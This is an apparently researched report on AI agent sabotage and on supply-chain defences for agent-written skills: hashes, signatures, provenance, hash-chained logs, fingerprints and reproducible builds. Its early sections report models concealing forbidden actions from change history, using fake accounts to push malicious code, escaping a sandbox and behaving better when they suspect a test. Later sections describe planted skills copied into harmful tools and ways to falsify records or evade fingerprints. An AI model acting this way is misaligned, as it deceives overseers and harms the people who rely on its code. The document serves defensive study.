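Sabotage here means that a model knowingly adds harmful behaviour for some purpose other than its task. The best public evidence on whether this happens comes from the system cards and risk reports that AI labs publish about their models.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports rule-breaking in fewer than 0.01% of the model replies it monitored. The model broke rules to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no overtly malicious actions or long-term deception in its monitoring.

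That rate is low, but an agent may need hundreds of completions for one task. If a task took 500 completions and incidents were spread evenly, a rate of 0.01% would affect about 5% of tasks. Incidents probably cluster, which would make the share smaller.

An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, took a forbidden action and then tried to conceal it in fewer than 0.001% of interactions, according to *Section 4a*, an online summary of its system card. This included keeping edits out of a project's change history, which reviewers would normally consult. The most serious incidents happened before the training that did most to correct such behaviour. Concealing a forbidden action is closer to sabotage than raising a score is, but it isn't the same as planting harmful code to run later.

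A model has deliberately tried to get malicious code into software, but the software belonged to someone else. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a developer to approve harmful code.

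The incident shows that a model can knowingly attack code that other people rely on. But it happened during a hacking task, so it is weak evidence that a model doing ordinary programming would sabotage its own tools.

It also shows the limits of testing before release. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of the earlier Opus 4.8.

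According to its system card, Mythos 5.1 later exploited a vulnerability in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to limit what an agent can access. During a test by an outside partner, it used the vulnerability to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

In that incident, the model used access that nobody had given it. An agent wouldn't need such access to sabotage its skill library, because it already has permission to write there. A sandbox escape is therefore weak evidence about sabotage of stored code. A model might read a forbidden file only to finish a job, and it could write a harmful skill without leaving its sandbox. To measure this kind of sabotage, evaluators would have to examine what the agent left in its library as well as what it did during the task.

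Anthropic's largest published search has a similar gap. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The scan found four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. A harmful edit to a local skill might contain no web address, so the first stage could have missed it.

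No lab appears to have reported a model hiding harmful behaviour in its own skills or harness for later use. That is somewhat reassuring, but most published searches and tests were for something else.

### When the model suspects a test

Tests are also becoming harder to interpret. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that recognises such a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

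Suppose evaluators run 1,000 tests and see no sabotage. If the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, they can be 95% confident that it commits sabotage in less than about 0.3% of similar situations. But if it always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it suspects one 96% of the time, only 40 runs are informative, and they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 7%.

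A model can consider that it is in a test without believing it or changing what it does. The worst case is when this awareness affects a choice, and Anthropic estimates in its system card how often that happens, using readings of the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness affected a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

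A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Anthropic explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the result probably applies to both. But peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

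According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the situation that led to the July incident, but they disagree on whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested.

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases this argument on test results, its experience with earlier models, and how it trained the current ones. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the evidence from testing.

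Bad behaviour in a test is still informative, even if the model says it thought nobody would be harmed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the July exercise in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other companies and advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

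## What can hashes, signatures and provenance records catch?

Even if tests can't settle how a model behaves when it detects no monitoring, people can examine the files it produces. Software developers already do this with hashes, signatures and provenance records. A provenance record is a signed statement of who or what made a file, from which inputs and by which process. None of the three shows what a file will do when it runs.

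### One skill, four ways to go wrong

Suppose an agent writes a skill called summarise_tests, which runs a project's tests and lists the failures. A reviewer approves it, and the harness stores a hash of the file. Before each later use, the harness hashes the file again and loads it only if the hashes match.

Suppose the skill contains an extra line that sends the user's passwords to a stranger. Whether the hash helps depends on how the line got there.

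If an outsider, a faulty program or the agent adds the line after the approval, the file no longer matches the stored hash and the harness won't load it.

If the agent included a harmful line from the start and the reviewer missed it, the stored hash was computed from the harmful file, so the check passes every time. QIP's checksum failed to reveal the Induc virus for the same reason.

If the agent copied the line from a planted skill, the new file has a different hash, so a blocklist that includes the planted skill's hash won't catch it.

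Finally, whoever adds the line after approval may also be able to change the harness's stored hash to match the altered file. The check catches this only if it uses a hash stored where the agent can't change it, for example on another machine.

| How the harmful line got into the skill | Hash stored where the agent can change it | Hash stored beyond the agent's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the skill after approval | Caught | Caught |
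| The agent wrote it that way, and the reviewer missed it | Missed | Missed |
| The agent copied it from a planted skill, and the reviewer missed it | Missed | Missed |
| Someone altered both the skill and its stored hash | Missed | Caught |

Even a well-protected hash covers only the bytes that went into it. If a skill has the agent download and run a script, whoever controls the script can change it without changing the skill's hash. The harness also has to hash the exact bytes it will run, because a file can change between the check and the run.

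### Approving a folder instead of its contents

Some widely used agents have skipped this check for their own settings. In *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, the security company Mindgard tested Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Each asks whether the user trusts a project folder when they first open it, then loads the folder's configuration files without asking again, even if someone has changed them.

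Those files can name programs for the agent to start, so changing a file can be enough to take over a developer's computer. An attacker might use a collaborator's stolen account to replace a harmless command in a shared project. The next time the developer downloads the update and opens the agent, the agent runs the new command without a warning. Mindgard found nine more ways to exploit the same gap in Claude Code.

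Mindgard reported the problem to all three companies in February 2026, and none accepted it as a security flaw. Anthropic said that trusting a folder includes trusting its future contents, and that users should rely on code review to catch bad changes. OpenAI also worried that people would tire of repeated requests for approval.

Mindgard replies that these files seldom change, so the requests would be rare. Two other products already work this way. Microsoft's VS Code asks for approval again whenever such a configuration changes. The code editor Cursor used to tie approval to a program's name instead of the command it ran, but its developers fixed this within 13 days of learning about it in 2025.

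Mindgard proposes hashing the configuration files, and any scripts they refer to, when the user approves the folder. The agent would hash them again at every start and show the user any differences. Codex already computes a fingerprint of its project configuration, so it would only have to act on a mismatch.

This seems right for settings that stay the same for months. It would be harder to apply to skills, because an agent that keeps writing them would keep asking for approval. The agents in Wu and colleagues' experiment wrote a tool for each of 153 tasks, and few people would read 153 requests carefully.

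Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, expects overworked operators to approve everything. His design limits approval requests by freezing each skill once a session has loaded it. If the agent tries to edit a loaded skill, a person has to approve or refuse the edit, and the harness logs the decision along with the hashes from before and after the edit. It logs refused requests too. An approved edit counts as a new skill, which needs checking again before the next session.

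### What a signature by the agent shows

Anyone with write access to a stored hash can replace it with another valid hash. Replacing a signature requires the signer's private key, so an outsider who alters summarise_tests can't produce a matching signature.

That protection disappears if the agent holds the key and is also the source of the fault. The agent can sign a harmful skill it wrote, its own copy of code from a planted skill, or an approved skill it later altered. All of these signatures are valid, since they show only that the agent, or someone using its key, endorsed those exact bytes.

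Metere's list of threats includes an agent that writes, registers and uses a harmful skill because of a model error or misleading input. He argues that the system should treat such an agent like an attacker, even if nobody involved meant any harm.

Metere therefore gives each signed skill a separate verification level. A skill starts as unverified, so a person must approve every irreversible action it takes, such as sending an email. It reaches the next level when a trusted signer has examined it and vouches that it does only what it declares. The level above that also requires the skill to pass adversarial tests, and the highest requires a machine-checked proof, which he calls aspirational. The agent can't raise a skill's level during a session.

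The signed information also includes a version number that only goes up. This stops someone from putting back an old version with a known flaw, which a signature check alone would allow because the old signature is still valid. The harness rejects a version if it has already received a newer one.

Some companies now sign the skills they publish. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains how the company signs a whole skill folder, including its instructions, scripts and reference documents. The format it uses, OpenSSF Model Signing, lists the hash of every file and puts one signature over the list. If someone adds a file to the folder after signing, a strict check fails.

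NVIDIA scans and reviews each skill before signing it, and warns in its documentation that "Signing does not prove a skill is safe." The signature lets users confirm that they have the version NVIDIA reviewed, so the assurance it provides depends largely on the quality of that review. If an agent signs its own skill as soon as it writes it, the signature provides no evidence of safety, because the skill has not been reviewed.

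Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about registries that accept skills only from trusted signers. The rule stops an attacker who can't become a trusted signer from planting anything, but it has no effect if anyone can sign. In a third case, where an agent is a trusted signer, its signature would let its own bad copies through.

### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

A hash or signature describes one version of a skill. People need a log of events to learn who approved it or when it changed. The log should be append-only, meaning that programs can add entries but can't change or delete old ones. Otherwise, an agent that altered a skill could also erase the evidence.

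A hash chain makes such tampering visible. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h₁ = H(e₁)

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

In a hash-chained log, each entry's hash is computed from that entry and the previous hash. Suppose a log has four entries: the agent wrote summarise_tests, a test failed, a reviewer approved the skill anyway, and the harness loaded it. If someone changes the second entry to "a test passed", the second hash changes, and so do the third and fourth. Anyone who kept the original fourth hash can tell that the log is different.

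However, a person or program that can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate every hash in it. The new chain would be consistent, just as an altered skill matches its stored hash if someone has changed both. The chain therefore helps only if the latest hash is also stored somewhere else. Metere's design relies on the assumption that no attacker can tamper with the log's storage.

Public transparency logs publish their latest hash so that many people can keep a copy. They usually arrange entries in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one is left. This keeps the proof that an entry is in the log short. With a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

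*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a hash chain of everything an agent does, signed with a key that the system's kernel protects. This should make it difficult for the agent to deny an action afterwards. The paper presents only a design and leaves performance tests for later papers.

A log can also be intact and wrong. If the agent logs that all tests passed, the chain preserves that claim whether or not it is true. *Evidence-Calibrated Runtime Reconstruction for Agent Skills Across Heterogeneous Coding Agents* (2026) warns against treating an agent's report of success as an independently verified result. The program that ran the tests should therefore write the entry. If the harness never recorded an event, checking the chain will not reveal that it is missing.

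### In-toto, SLSA and Sigstore

Provenance records add the history of how a file came to exist. Developers of ordinary software often combine three projects to make them.

In-toto provides a general format for statements that identify a file by its hash and make a claim about it, such as how it was built. The format can carry many kinds of claim, so a user has to know whose signature to expect on each.

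SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a format for a build's provenance record, with fields for the type of build, the settings, the source and other inputs, and the service that ran the build. The build service signs the record, and users decide which build services to trust. Higher SLSA levels set stricter security requirements for the service, which make the record harder to forge.

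Sigstore handles the signing. It checks an identity, such as a particular project's build process, and issues a certificate that lasts for minutes, so developers don't have to guard a private key for years. It also records the signature in a public log.

| Record | What it states | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| In-toto statement | That a claim applies to a file with a certain hash | Whoever makes the claim |
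| SLSA build provenance | Which service built the file, from which inputs and with which settings | The build service |
| Sigstore certificate | Which identity controlled the signing key at the time | Sigstore's certificate authority |

For example, the software package *TRACE v0.1*, published on the Python registry PyPI, has an in-toto statement that gives its hash. The accompanying details identify the exact source version, the GitHub workflow that built and published the package, and entry 1803839626 in Sigstore's log. Anyone who downloads the package can check that it came from the expected project.

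Provenance records can expose a file that bypassed the normal build process. SLSA gives the example of Codecov, where an attacker used stolen credentials to upload a malicious file directly to the download site. Provenance would have shown that Codecov's build process hadn't produced the file.

Hashes, signatures and provenance records are much less useful when an attack goes through the project's legitimate build process. On 11 May 2026, attackers who had got inside the build process of TanStack, a popular collection of JavaScript tools, published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls this the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid SLSA provenance. As Patch Day Alert's *The malware was signed. The signature was real. The package was poison* explains, the certificates correctly identified TanStack's workflow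 as the builder of the packages.

An agent that writes a harmful skill can produce the same result without breaking into anything. The build service may be secure and the record accurate, but the code it was given to build is harmful. According to its specification, SLSA doesn't assess code quality or address producers who write malicious software on purpose.

SLSA also rates each file separately from the files it depends on. If summarise_tests calls three older skills, a good record for summarise_tests doesn't cover those three, so someone has to check each of their records too.

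### What to record when an agent writes a skill

A build record can be adapted to an agent. The prompt takes the place of the source code, and the model and harness take the place of the build service. The other inputs are whatever the model read while it was writing. A useful record for summarise_tests would contain at least these fields:

| Field | What to record | What it lets people find later |
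|---|---|---|
| Skill | The hash of every file, and of the version it replaces | Changes since approval |
| Model | The provider and exact version, plus a hash of the weights if available | Skills written by a model that turns out to be faulty |
| Harness | A hash of its code, standing prompts and settings | Skills written while the harness was subverted |
| Prompt | The full request | Behaviour that nobody asked for |
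| Material read | The hash of every skill, document, web page and tool result sent to the model | Skills that may contain copied code |
| Tests | The hash of the tests, their results and the program that ran them | Skills that passed only because the tests were poisoned |
| Approver | Who approved which hash, and when | Skills that nobody approved |

The material the agent read is the hardest field to record correctly. The harness supplies all the text the model receives, so in principle it can hash all of that text. But if it records only its official skill searches, it would miss a skill that the agent opened with an ordinary file-viewing command, so it also has to record the output of every command.

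The model field in a provenance record is less reliable when a company rents access to a model instead of running its own copy, because it can't hash the weights and has to trust the provider's label.

An agent that can edit its own harness could also falsify these records, so the program that makes and signs them has to be outside the agent's control. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* explains that, for ordinary software, SLSA's format is a way to exchange evidence, not produce it. The build system, the file store and the service that controls the build each have to supply their part. If the agent fills in all seven fields itself, the record is still only the agent's own account in a standard format.

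### What agents' records contain in 2026

Most skill libraries record far less than this. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of 163 research skills. All have a version number and 159 list an author. That is good record-keeping by current standards, but labels typed into a file don't prove who wrote a skill or which version it is.

Some tools add a lockfile, which lists the exact version and hash of everything installed. Bhardwaj (2026) points out in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* that a lockfile made only of hashes can detect tampering but involves no analysis of what the code does. His tool, SkillFortify, adds the results of such an analysis to each entry. On a benchmark of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, the analysis flagged no harmless skills and missed about 7% of the malicious ones.

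Other formats record who wrote the code. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a record that marks each range of lines as the work of a human, an AI or both. The record can also include the model's name and a link to the conversation that produced the code. Most of this is optional, and a valid record may show only that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50.

Agent Trace has no field for a signature. Its examples identify code with a 32-bit murmur3 hash, which is fast to compute but not designed to resist forgery. The hash is adequate for its purpose of tracking code as it moves around a file, but not for detecting an attacker's changes. In April 2026, the software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) reported early interest in the format. A small open-source tool, *agentdiff*, does sign its records, which contain the agent's name, the model, the lines the agent wrote and an excerpt from the prompt.

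To find out what the model read, people need a record of the whole session. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, defines a format for such records. The format covers messages, tool calls, reasoning and system events, and supports signatures. If a harness recorded every step this way, an investigator could search the records for a planted skill.

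TRACE, the specification behind the PyPI package, goes further in proving which software was running. The processor's security hardware backs its records, which can include hashes of the model's weights, the agent's rules and the transcript of its tool calls. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, the security company OPAQUE developed TRACE with support from AMD, Intel and Microsoft, and the Linux Foundation took over its governance in August 2026.

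This would help if someone had swapped the model or switched off a rule, but it wouldn't reveal that an approved model had written a bad skill while following every rule. TRACE also stores a hash of the transcript, which can confirm that a saved transcript is genuine. Someone still has to save the transcript, because the hash doesn't reveal which skills the agent read.

*Learning by Doing* (2026) describes Zep, a product that comes closer to recording a skill's ancestry. Zep saves each attempt at a task, builds skills from the attempts that succeeded, and links every version of a skill to its evidence. Ying and colleagues recommended links of this kind. No one can change an existing version, and restoring an old one creates a new version. Zep also scans each new skill before agents can use it.

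To account for copied code, the record also has to include skills that the agent read but didn't run. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes listing, for each run, which skills were installed, which the agent could see and which it activated, along with the dependencies between them. The mechanisms for this already exist separately, but the combined list is only a proposal.

None of these formats appears to put all seven fields into one signed record for each skill. An organisation could cover most of the fields by combining a session record with a list of approved hashes.

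### Tracing the copies of a planted skill

Wu and colleagues' experiment shows how useful such a record would be. With eight planted skills in the library, DeepSeek-V4-Pro encountered at least one of them on 120 of 153 tasks (78.4%) and wrote 64 harmful copies.

Suppose the library's owner then discovers the planted skills. Deleting them by their hashes removes all eight but leaves the 64 copies. If the owner has a record of what the model read, they can also delete every skill written after it saw a planted one. Assuming the agent stored one skill per task, that would remove all the copies, along with 56 harmless skills:

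| What the owner deletes | Agent's skills deleted | Harmful copies left | Harmless skills lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight planted skills | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| The planted skills and everything written after reading one | 120 | 0 | 56 |
| The planted skills and everything the agent wrote | 153 | 0 | 89 |

Nearly half of the 120 deleted skills were harmless. The owner could instead set all 120 aside for review, but that is only 33 fewer than reviewing every skill. The record narrows the review so little because the planted skills were relevant to most of the tasks.

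Across all 500 tasks in the benchmark, the planted skills came up less often, on about 334 tasks, and the model wrote about 129 copies of them. Checking a record of what the model read would clear a third of the skills it wrote, but only 39% of those marked as suspect would be harmful.

The record becomes less useful the longer the planted skills go unnoticed. To find copies of copies, the owner has to suspect every skill the agent wrote after reading another suspect skill. In Wu and colleagues' longer experiment, new skills replaced 116 of the library's 232 ordinary skills after the first round. If 78.4% of the new skills were suspect, that would be about 91 skills, or 39% of the library.

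If the harness picked the agent's five skills for each task at random, the chance of avoiding every suspect one would be 0.61⁵, or about 8%. So after one more round, roughly 92% of the newly written skills would be suspect. The real harness doesn't choose at random, so this is a rough estimate, but it suggests the owner would soon suspect almost everything.

A record of what the model read is therefore most useful when the owner discovers the attack early, or when the planted skill matches only a few tasks. Otherwise, the owner also needs a way to tell which of the suspect skills contain the harmful code.

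### Fingerprints that survive rewriting

One option is a fingerprint that, unlike an ordinary hash, changes only slightly when the skill does.

*Per-Component Skill Identity* (Liu, Wu and Li, 2026) splits a skill into its instructions, its code and its list of tools. It turns each part into an embedding, as Voyager does with its skill descriptions, and then reduces each embedding to 320 bits. Each bit records which side of a randomly chosen boundary the embedding falls on, so similar parts share most of their bits.

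To compare two versions of a part, they count the bits that differ:

similarity = 1 − (number of different bits ÷ 320)

If 32 bits differ, the similarity is 0.90. The overall score is a weighted average of the parts' scores, and the researchers treat two skills as near-copies if it is at least 0.85. The parts' scores also show where a change is. If the code scores 1.00 and the instructions score 0.75, someone has probably rewritten the instructions and left the code alone.

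The method worked well on rewritten skills. Liu and colleagues had a language model rewrite each of five skills in ten ways, including renaming everything in the code and translating it into another programming language. The fingerprint recognised 49 or 50 of the 50 rewritten versions, depending on the run. A simpler method, which compares the wording, recognised 45.

The fingerprint raised no false alarms in that test, but each run included only ten pairs of unrelated skills. A larger comparison of 502 harmless skills gives stronger evidence that false alarms are rare. The fingerprint marked 11 of 125,678 pairs as near-copies, and all 11 shared material.

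Results on malicious skills depended on whether the original was known:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Harmful instructions or code added to a known skill by a program | 335 of 360 recognised as near-copies of a harmless skill (93%) |
| Malicious skills found in real use | 3 of 44 recognised as near-copies of a harmless skill |
| Comparing skills with known malicious ones, at the best threshold | 81% of malicious skills caught, 32% of harmless ones wrongly flagged |
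| The same comparison, at the usual threshold of 0.85 | 13% of malicious skills caught, 3% of harmless ones wrongly flagged |
| A separate check of what each skill does | 97.8% of malicious skills caught, 7.2% of harmless ones wrongly flagged |

The fingerprint works well for identifying related skills but poorly for determining whether they are safe, since a malicious skill can be almost identical to the harmless one it came from. Even the 81% is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the best threshold using the same skills they tested it on.

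They suggest using a match to find the approved version, then comparing exact hashes to see which parts have changed and need checking first. The hashes matter because a small edit can do a lot of damage. Among the tampered skills that they could pair with a clean original, 252 had altered instructions, and all 252 still scored above 0.85. In many of them, the change was the line telling the agent to run the harmful script.

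Nobody appears to have tried this fingerprinting on skills like DeepSeek-V4-Pro's copies, which may be harder to recognise. Liu and colleagues' rewritten skills kept the same purpose, but an agent that copies from a planted skill puts the harmful code into a tool for a different job. The fingerprint covers all of the tool's code, so a short copied section might hardly change it. Fingerprinting smaller pieces of code might work better, though it would probably also match more of the routine code that harmless skills share.

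An attacker could also try to evade the fingerprint. The method for calculating its 320 bits is public, and changing about 48 of them would bring a part below the threshold. Liu and colleagues did not test how hard it would be to do this while keeping the skill working.

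## Can others rebuild what the agent built and get the same bytes?

A provenance record can link an executable to its source code, but readers have to trust the service that signed the record. If the build is reproducible, they can compile the same source themselves and check whether the bytes match. When an agent wrote the source, this checks only the last step, compilation. Repeating the agent's work from the original request may produce a different program, because a model can respond differently to the same request.

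A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can make a bit-for-bit identical copy. Levsen (2026) gives this definition in *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk about making the Linux distribution Debian reproducible.

### Why two builds of the same source differ

Levsen's list of common causes of differing builds repeats "timestamps" six times, then gives build paths and "all the rest". Many build tools write the current date into the finished file, so Tuesday's build differs from Monday's. Some also record the build folder, which varies between developers. An archiving tool may add files in the order the disk lists them, which can also vary.

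Developers can fix most of these problems by using the date of the last source change, building in a folder with a standard name and sorting the files. The Reproducible Builds project maintains two tools that help, according to its monthly report Reproducible Builds (2026). Disorderfs deliberately makes the file system behave inconsistently to expose hidden problems. Diffoscope shows where two finished files differ.

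*A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) measured the causes of mismatches in nixpkgs, the collection of more than 100,000 packages behind NixOS. The researchers rebuilt 29 snapshots of it from 2015 to 2024. Of the roughly 166,000 mismatches they analysed, 13.0% contained a build date and 4.3% contained settings from the build machine, such as its number of processor cores. The four causes they searched for explained only 19.2% of the mismatches.

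Compilers cause many of the rest. In the latest snapshot, 70% of the packages that didn't match were written in Haskell, whose compiler can produce different output from the same source. The compiler's developers have added an option that fixes this, but it is off by default because it slows compiling slightly.

### How rebuilders compare results

When Debian builds a package, it saves a description of the build environment. A program called rebuilderd uses that description to repeat the build, then compares the result with the file Debian distributes. Anyone can run rebuilderd, and five or six installations check Debian packages. Levsen runs one and wants more people to do the same, so that users don't have to put all their trust in him.

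*Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) describes a similar system for Nix that collects results from many builders. After each build, the builder's computer hashes the build recipe and the finished files, signs the hashes and sends them to a server. If three builders use the same recipe and one gets a different hash, people know which package to investigate. The system had collected more than 150,000 reports by early 2026, though it still relies on one central server.

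The share of software that passes such tests varies enormously:

| Software | Identical when rebuilt |
|---|---|
| Debian packages, 2013 | 24% |
| Debian's next release, May 2026 | 97.2% |
| Nixpkgs, 2015 | 35% |
| Nixpkgs, 2024 | 93% |
| Popular Python packages, 2026 | 15.4% or 19.1%, depending on the rebuilding tool |
| Docker images, 2026 | 2.7% |

The 2013 figure comes from *Reproducible Builds in Language Package Managers* (Nesbitt, 2026), and the 97.2% is Levsen's figure for the most common type of processor. Debian now keeps new packages out of its next release if they can't be reproduced, and blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible.

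The Docker figure, from an earlier monthly report by Reproducible Builds (2026), covers only images that researchers could build. Changing the build settings raised it to about 21%. These low rates matter because many agents run inside Docker containers and install Python packages as they work.

Most mismatches are probably harmless. The Python researchers wrote a tool that ignores differences they consider irrelevant, and it accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that used matching source. But people then have to trust its rules about what is irrelevant. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann argue that the nixpkgs results show this compromise may be unnecessary. That seems right for a collection with one controlled build system, but Python packages come from thousands of developers with their own set-ups.

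Harmless mismatches also make an attack easier to hide. In Levsen's figures, 512 source packages in Debian's next release fail the test on that one type of processor, and a backdoored package would add only one more failure.

### When every rebuilder uses the same infected tool

A match shows that the executable came from the stated source, built with the stated tools. If the SolarWinds build had been reproducible, a rebuild on a machine without Sunspot would have given different bytes and exposed the attack. A match doesn't show that the source is safe, because, as Levsen points out, insecure software is still insecure when it builds reproducibly.

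Having several rebuilders helps only if an attacker would have to compromise each one separately. Suppose each of three rebuilders has a 1% chance of being compromised. If those chances are independent, the probability that all three are compromised is 0.01³, or one in a million. But if they all use the same ready-made tool, and that tool has a 1% chance of being infected, the probability that they all produce the same bad file is at least 1%, no matter how many rebuilders there are.

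The strip attack on NixOS works this way, as Malka and colleagues note, so comparing results does not reveal it. This is hard to avoid because the definition of a reproducible build requires rebuilders to use the same environment, which includes the infected tool.

The 93% figure for nixpkgs has the same limitation. The researchers rebuilt packages using prebuilt tools and libraries downloaded from the project's own server. If one of those tools had been infected as strip was, the original and the rebuilt package could both have contained the hidden code, and the researchers would have counted them as a match.

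Building the tools from source too would be a stronger test, but it is much harder. The researchers calculated that if nobody could download finished files, an average of 35.6% of packages in 18 of the 29 snapshots would have been impossible to build because something they depended on had failed. Across all 29 snapshots, just over half of such failures traced back to builds that worked on a second try. Even a complete rebuild would have to start from some ready-made programs.

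### Starting from a few hundred bytes

Bootstrappable builds reduce the number and size of those ready-made programs until people can inspect them. The NixOS seed includes a full C compiler, whose machine code is far too long to read. Guix, a similar system, can start from a 357-byte binary.

That binary can do very little, but it can build a slightly more capable program from readable source. That program builds another, and the chain continues until it produces a simple C compiler, which can compile an old version of a standard compiler. The old version can then compile successively newer ones. Every step after the first starts from source that people can read, so the chain doesn't rely on a prebuilt copy of strip or the compiler that could be infected.

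Another approach is to start from a tool that exists in many versions. Laurent Huberdeau's master's thesis, also covered by Reproducible Builds, presents pnut, a C compiler that can build itself using any standard Unix shell. People can start from different shells, so an attacker would have to infect several of them. Both approaches still require people to trust the processor and operating system that run the build.

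An agent has no equivalent of the 357-byte seed. It needs a capable model from the first step, and a model's weights are too large to read. In principle, someone could train the model again from readable code and data, but nobody could read that much data, and few organisations could afford the training.

### From a request to source code

An agent's work has two links, and only the second is an ordinary build:

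request → source code → executable

Suppose an agent writes the skill summarise_tests in Go and compiles it. Anyone with the source and the same compiler can rebuild the executable and check that it matches the stored one. This would reveal an agent that showed reviewers clean source but stored an executable made from something else. If the skill is a Python script or a page of instructions, there is no separate executable to rebuild, and comparing hashes is enough to show that the agent runs the reviewed file.

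The first link is much less predictable. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. The same request often gives different answers even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token and the answer should stay the same.

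Computers round most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a calculator that keeps only three significant digits computes 1,000 + 4 as 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A language model can give different outputs for the same prompt mainly because a server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies with how busy the server is (Thinking Machines, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, quoted in Willison, 2025). A different batch size changes how the processor divides up its sums, and so how it rounds them (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). A common theory was that graphics processors do many sums at once and finish them in an unpredictable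 order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found this incomplete, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same processor gives identical results every time.

The resulting differences are tiny and usually have no effect. But if two tokens are almost equally likely, a small difference can change which one the model picks. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the program may differ too.

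Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant calculations so that they add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that, in a test of 1,000 identical requests, the ordinary software gave 80 different answers and the rewritten version gave only one. It puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34%.

Two widely used programs for running models, SGLang and vLLM, have since added similar modes. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* gives an example that works even at a temperature of 0.7, because the user supplies a seed, a number that fixes the random choices. A run with random choices can therefore be replayed if someone records the seed. A different processor or software version could still change the order of the sums, so the record should include both.

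### What an exact replay would show

An agent calls its model many times, so small variations add up. If each reply had a 95% chance of being the same, a session with 50 replies would repeat in full only about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). The agent's surroundings also change. A web page it read last month may now have different text, and a test may fail because a server is down.

Checking each reply separately is easier. The harness saves each reply along with everything it sent to the model, including the results of tool calls. An auditor sends each saved input to the same model again and compares the new reply with the saved one. The auditor doesn't have to repeat the web searches, and one mismatch doesn't affect the checks that follow.

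An exact match on replay would show that the named model gives this reply to this input. If someone changed the agent's source file after the model wrote it, the file would no longer match the replayed reply. Replay could also reveal that a provider used a cheaper model than the one it named.

The table shows what a rebuild and a replay would find, assuming that both work perfectly and that the auditor runs a clean copy of the named model:

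| What went wrong | Rebuilding the executable from source | Replaying the model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the executable | Mismatch | Match |
| Someone altered the source after the model wrote it | Match | Mismatch |
| A different model wrote the source | Match | Mismatch |
| The agent copied harmful code from a planted skill | Match | Match |
| The model added a backdoor on its own | Match | Match |
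| Every rebuilder used the same infected build tool | Match | Match |

In the last three rows, both tests pass even though the code is harmful. If the model tends to add a backdoor to login programs, an exact replay will add the same backdoor. The saved input at least gives an investigator a chance to find the planted skill.

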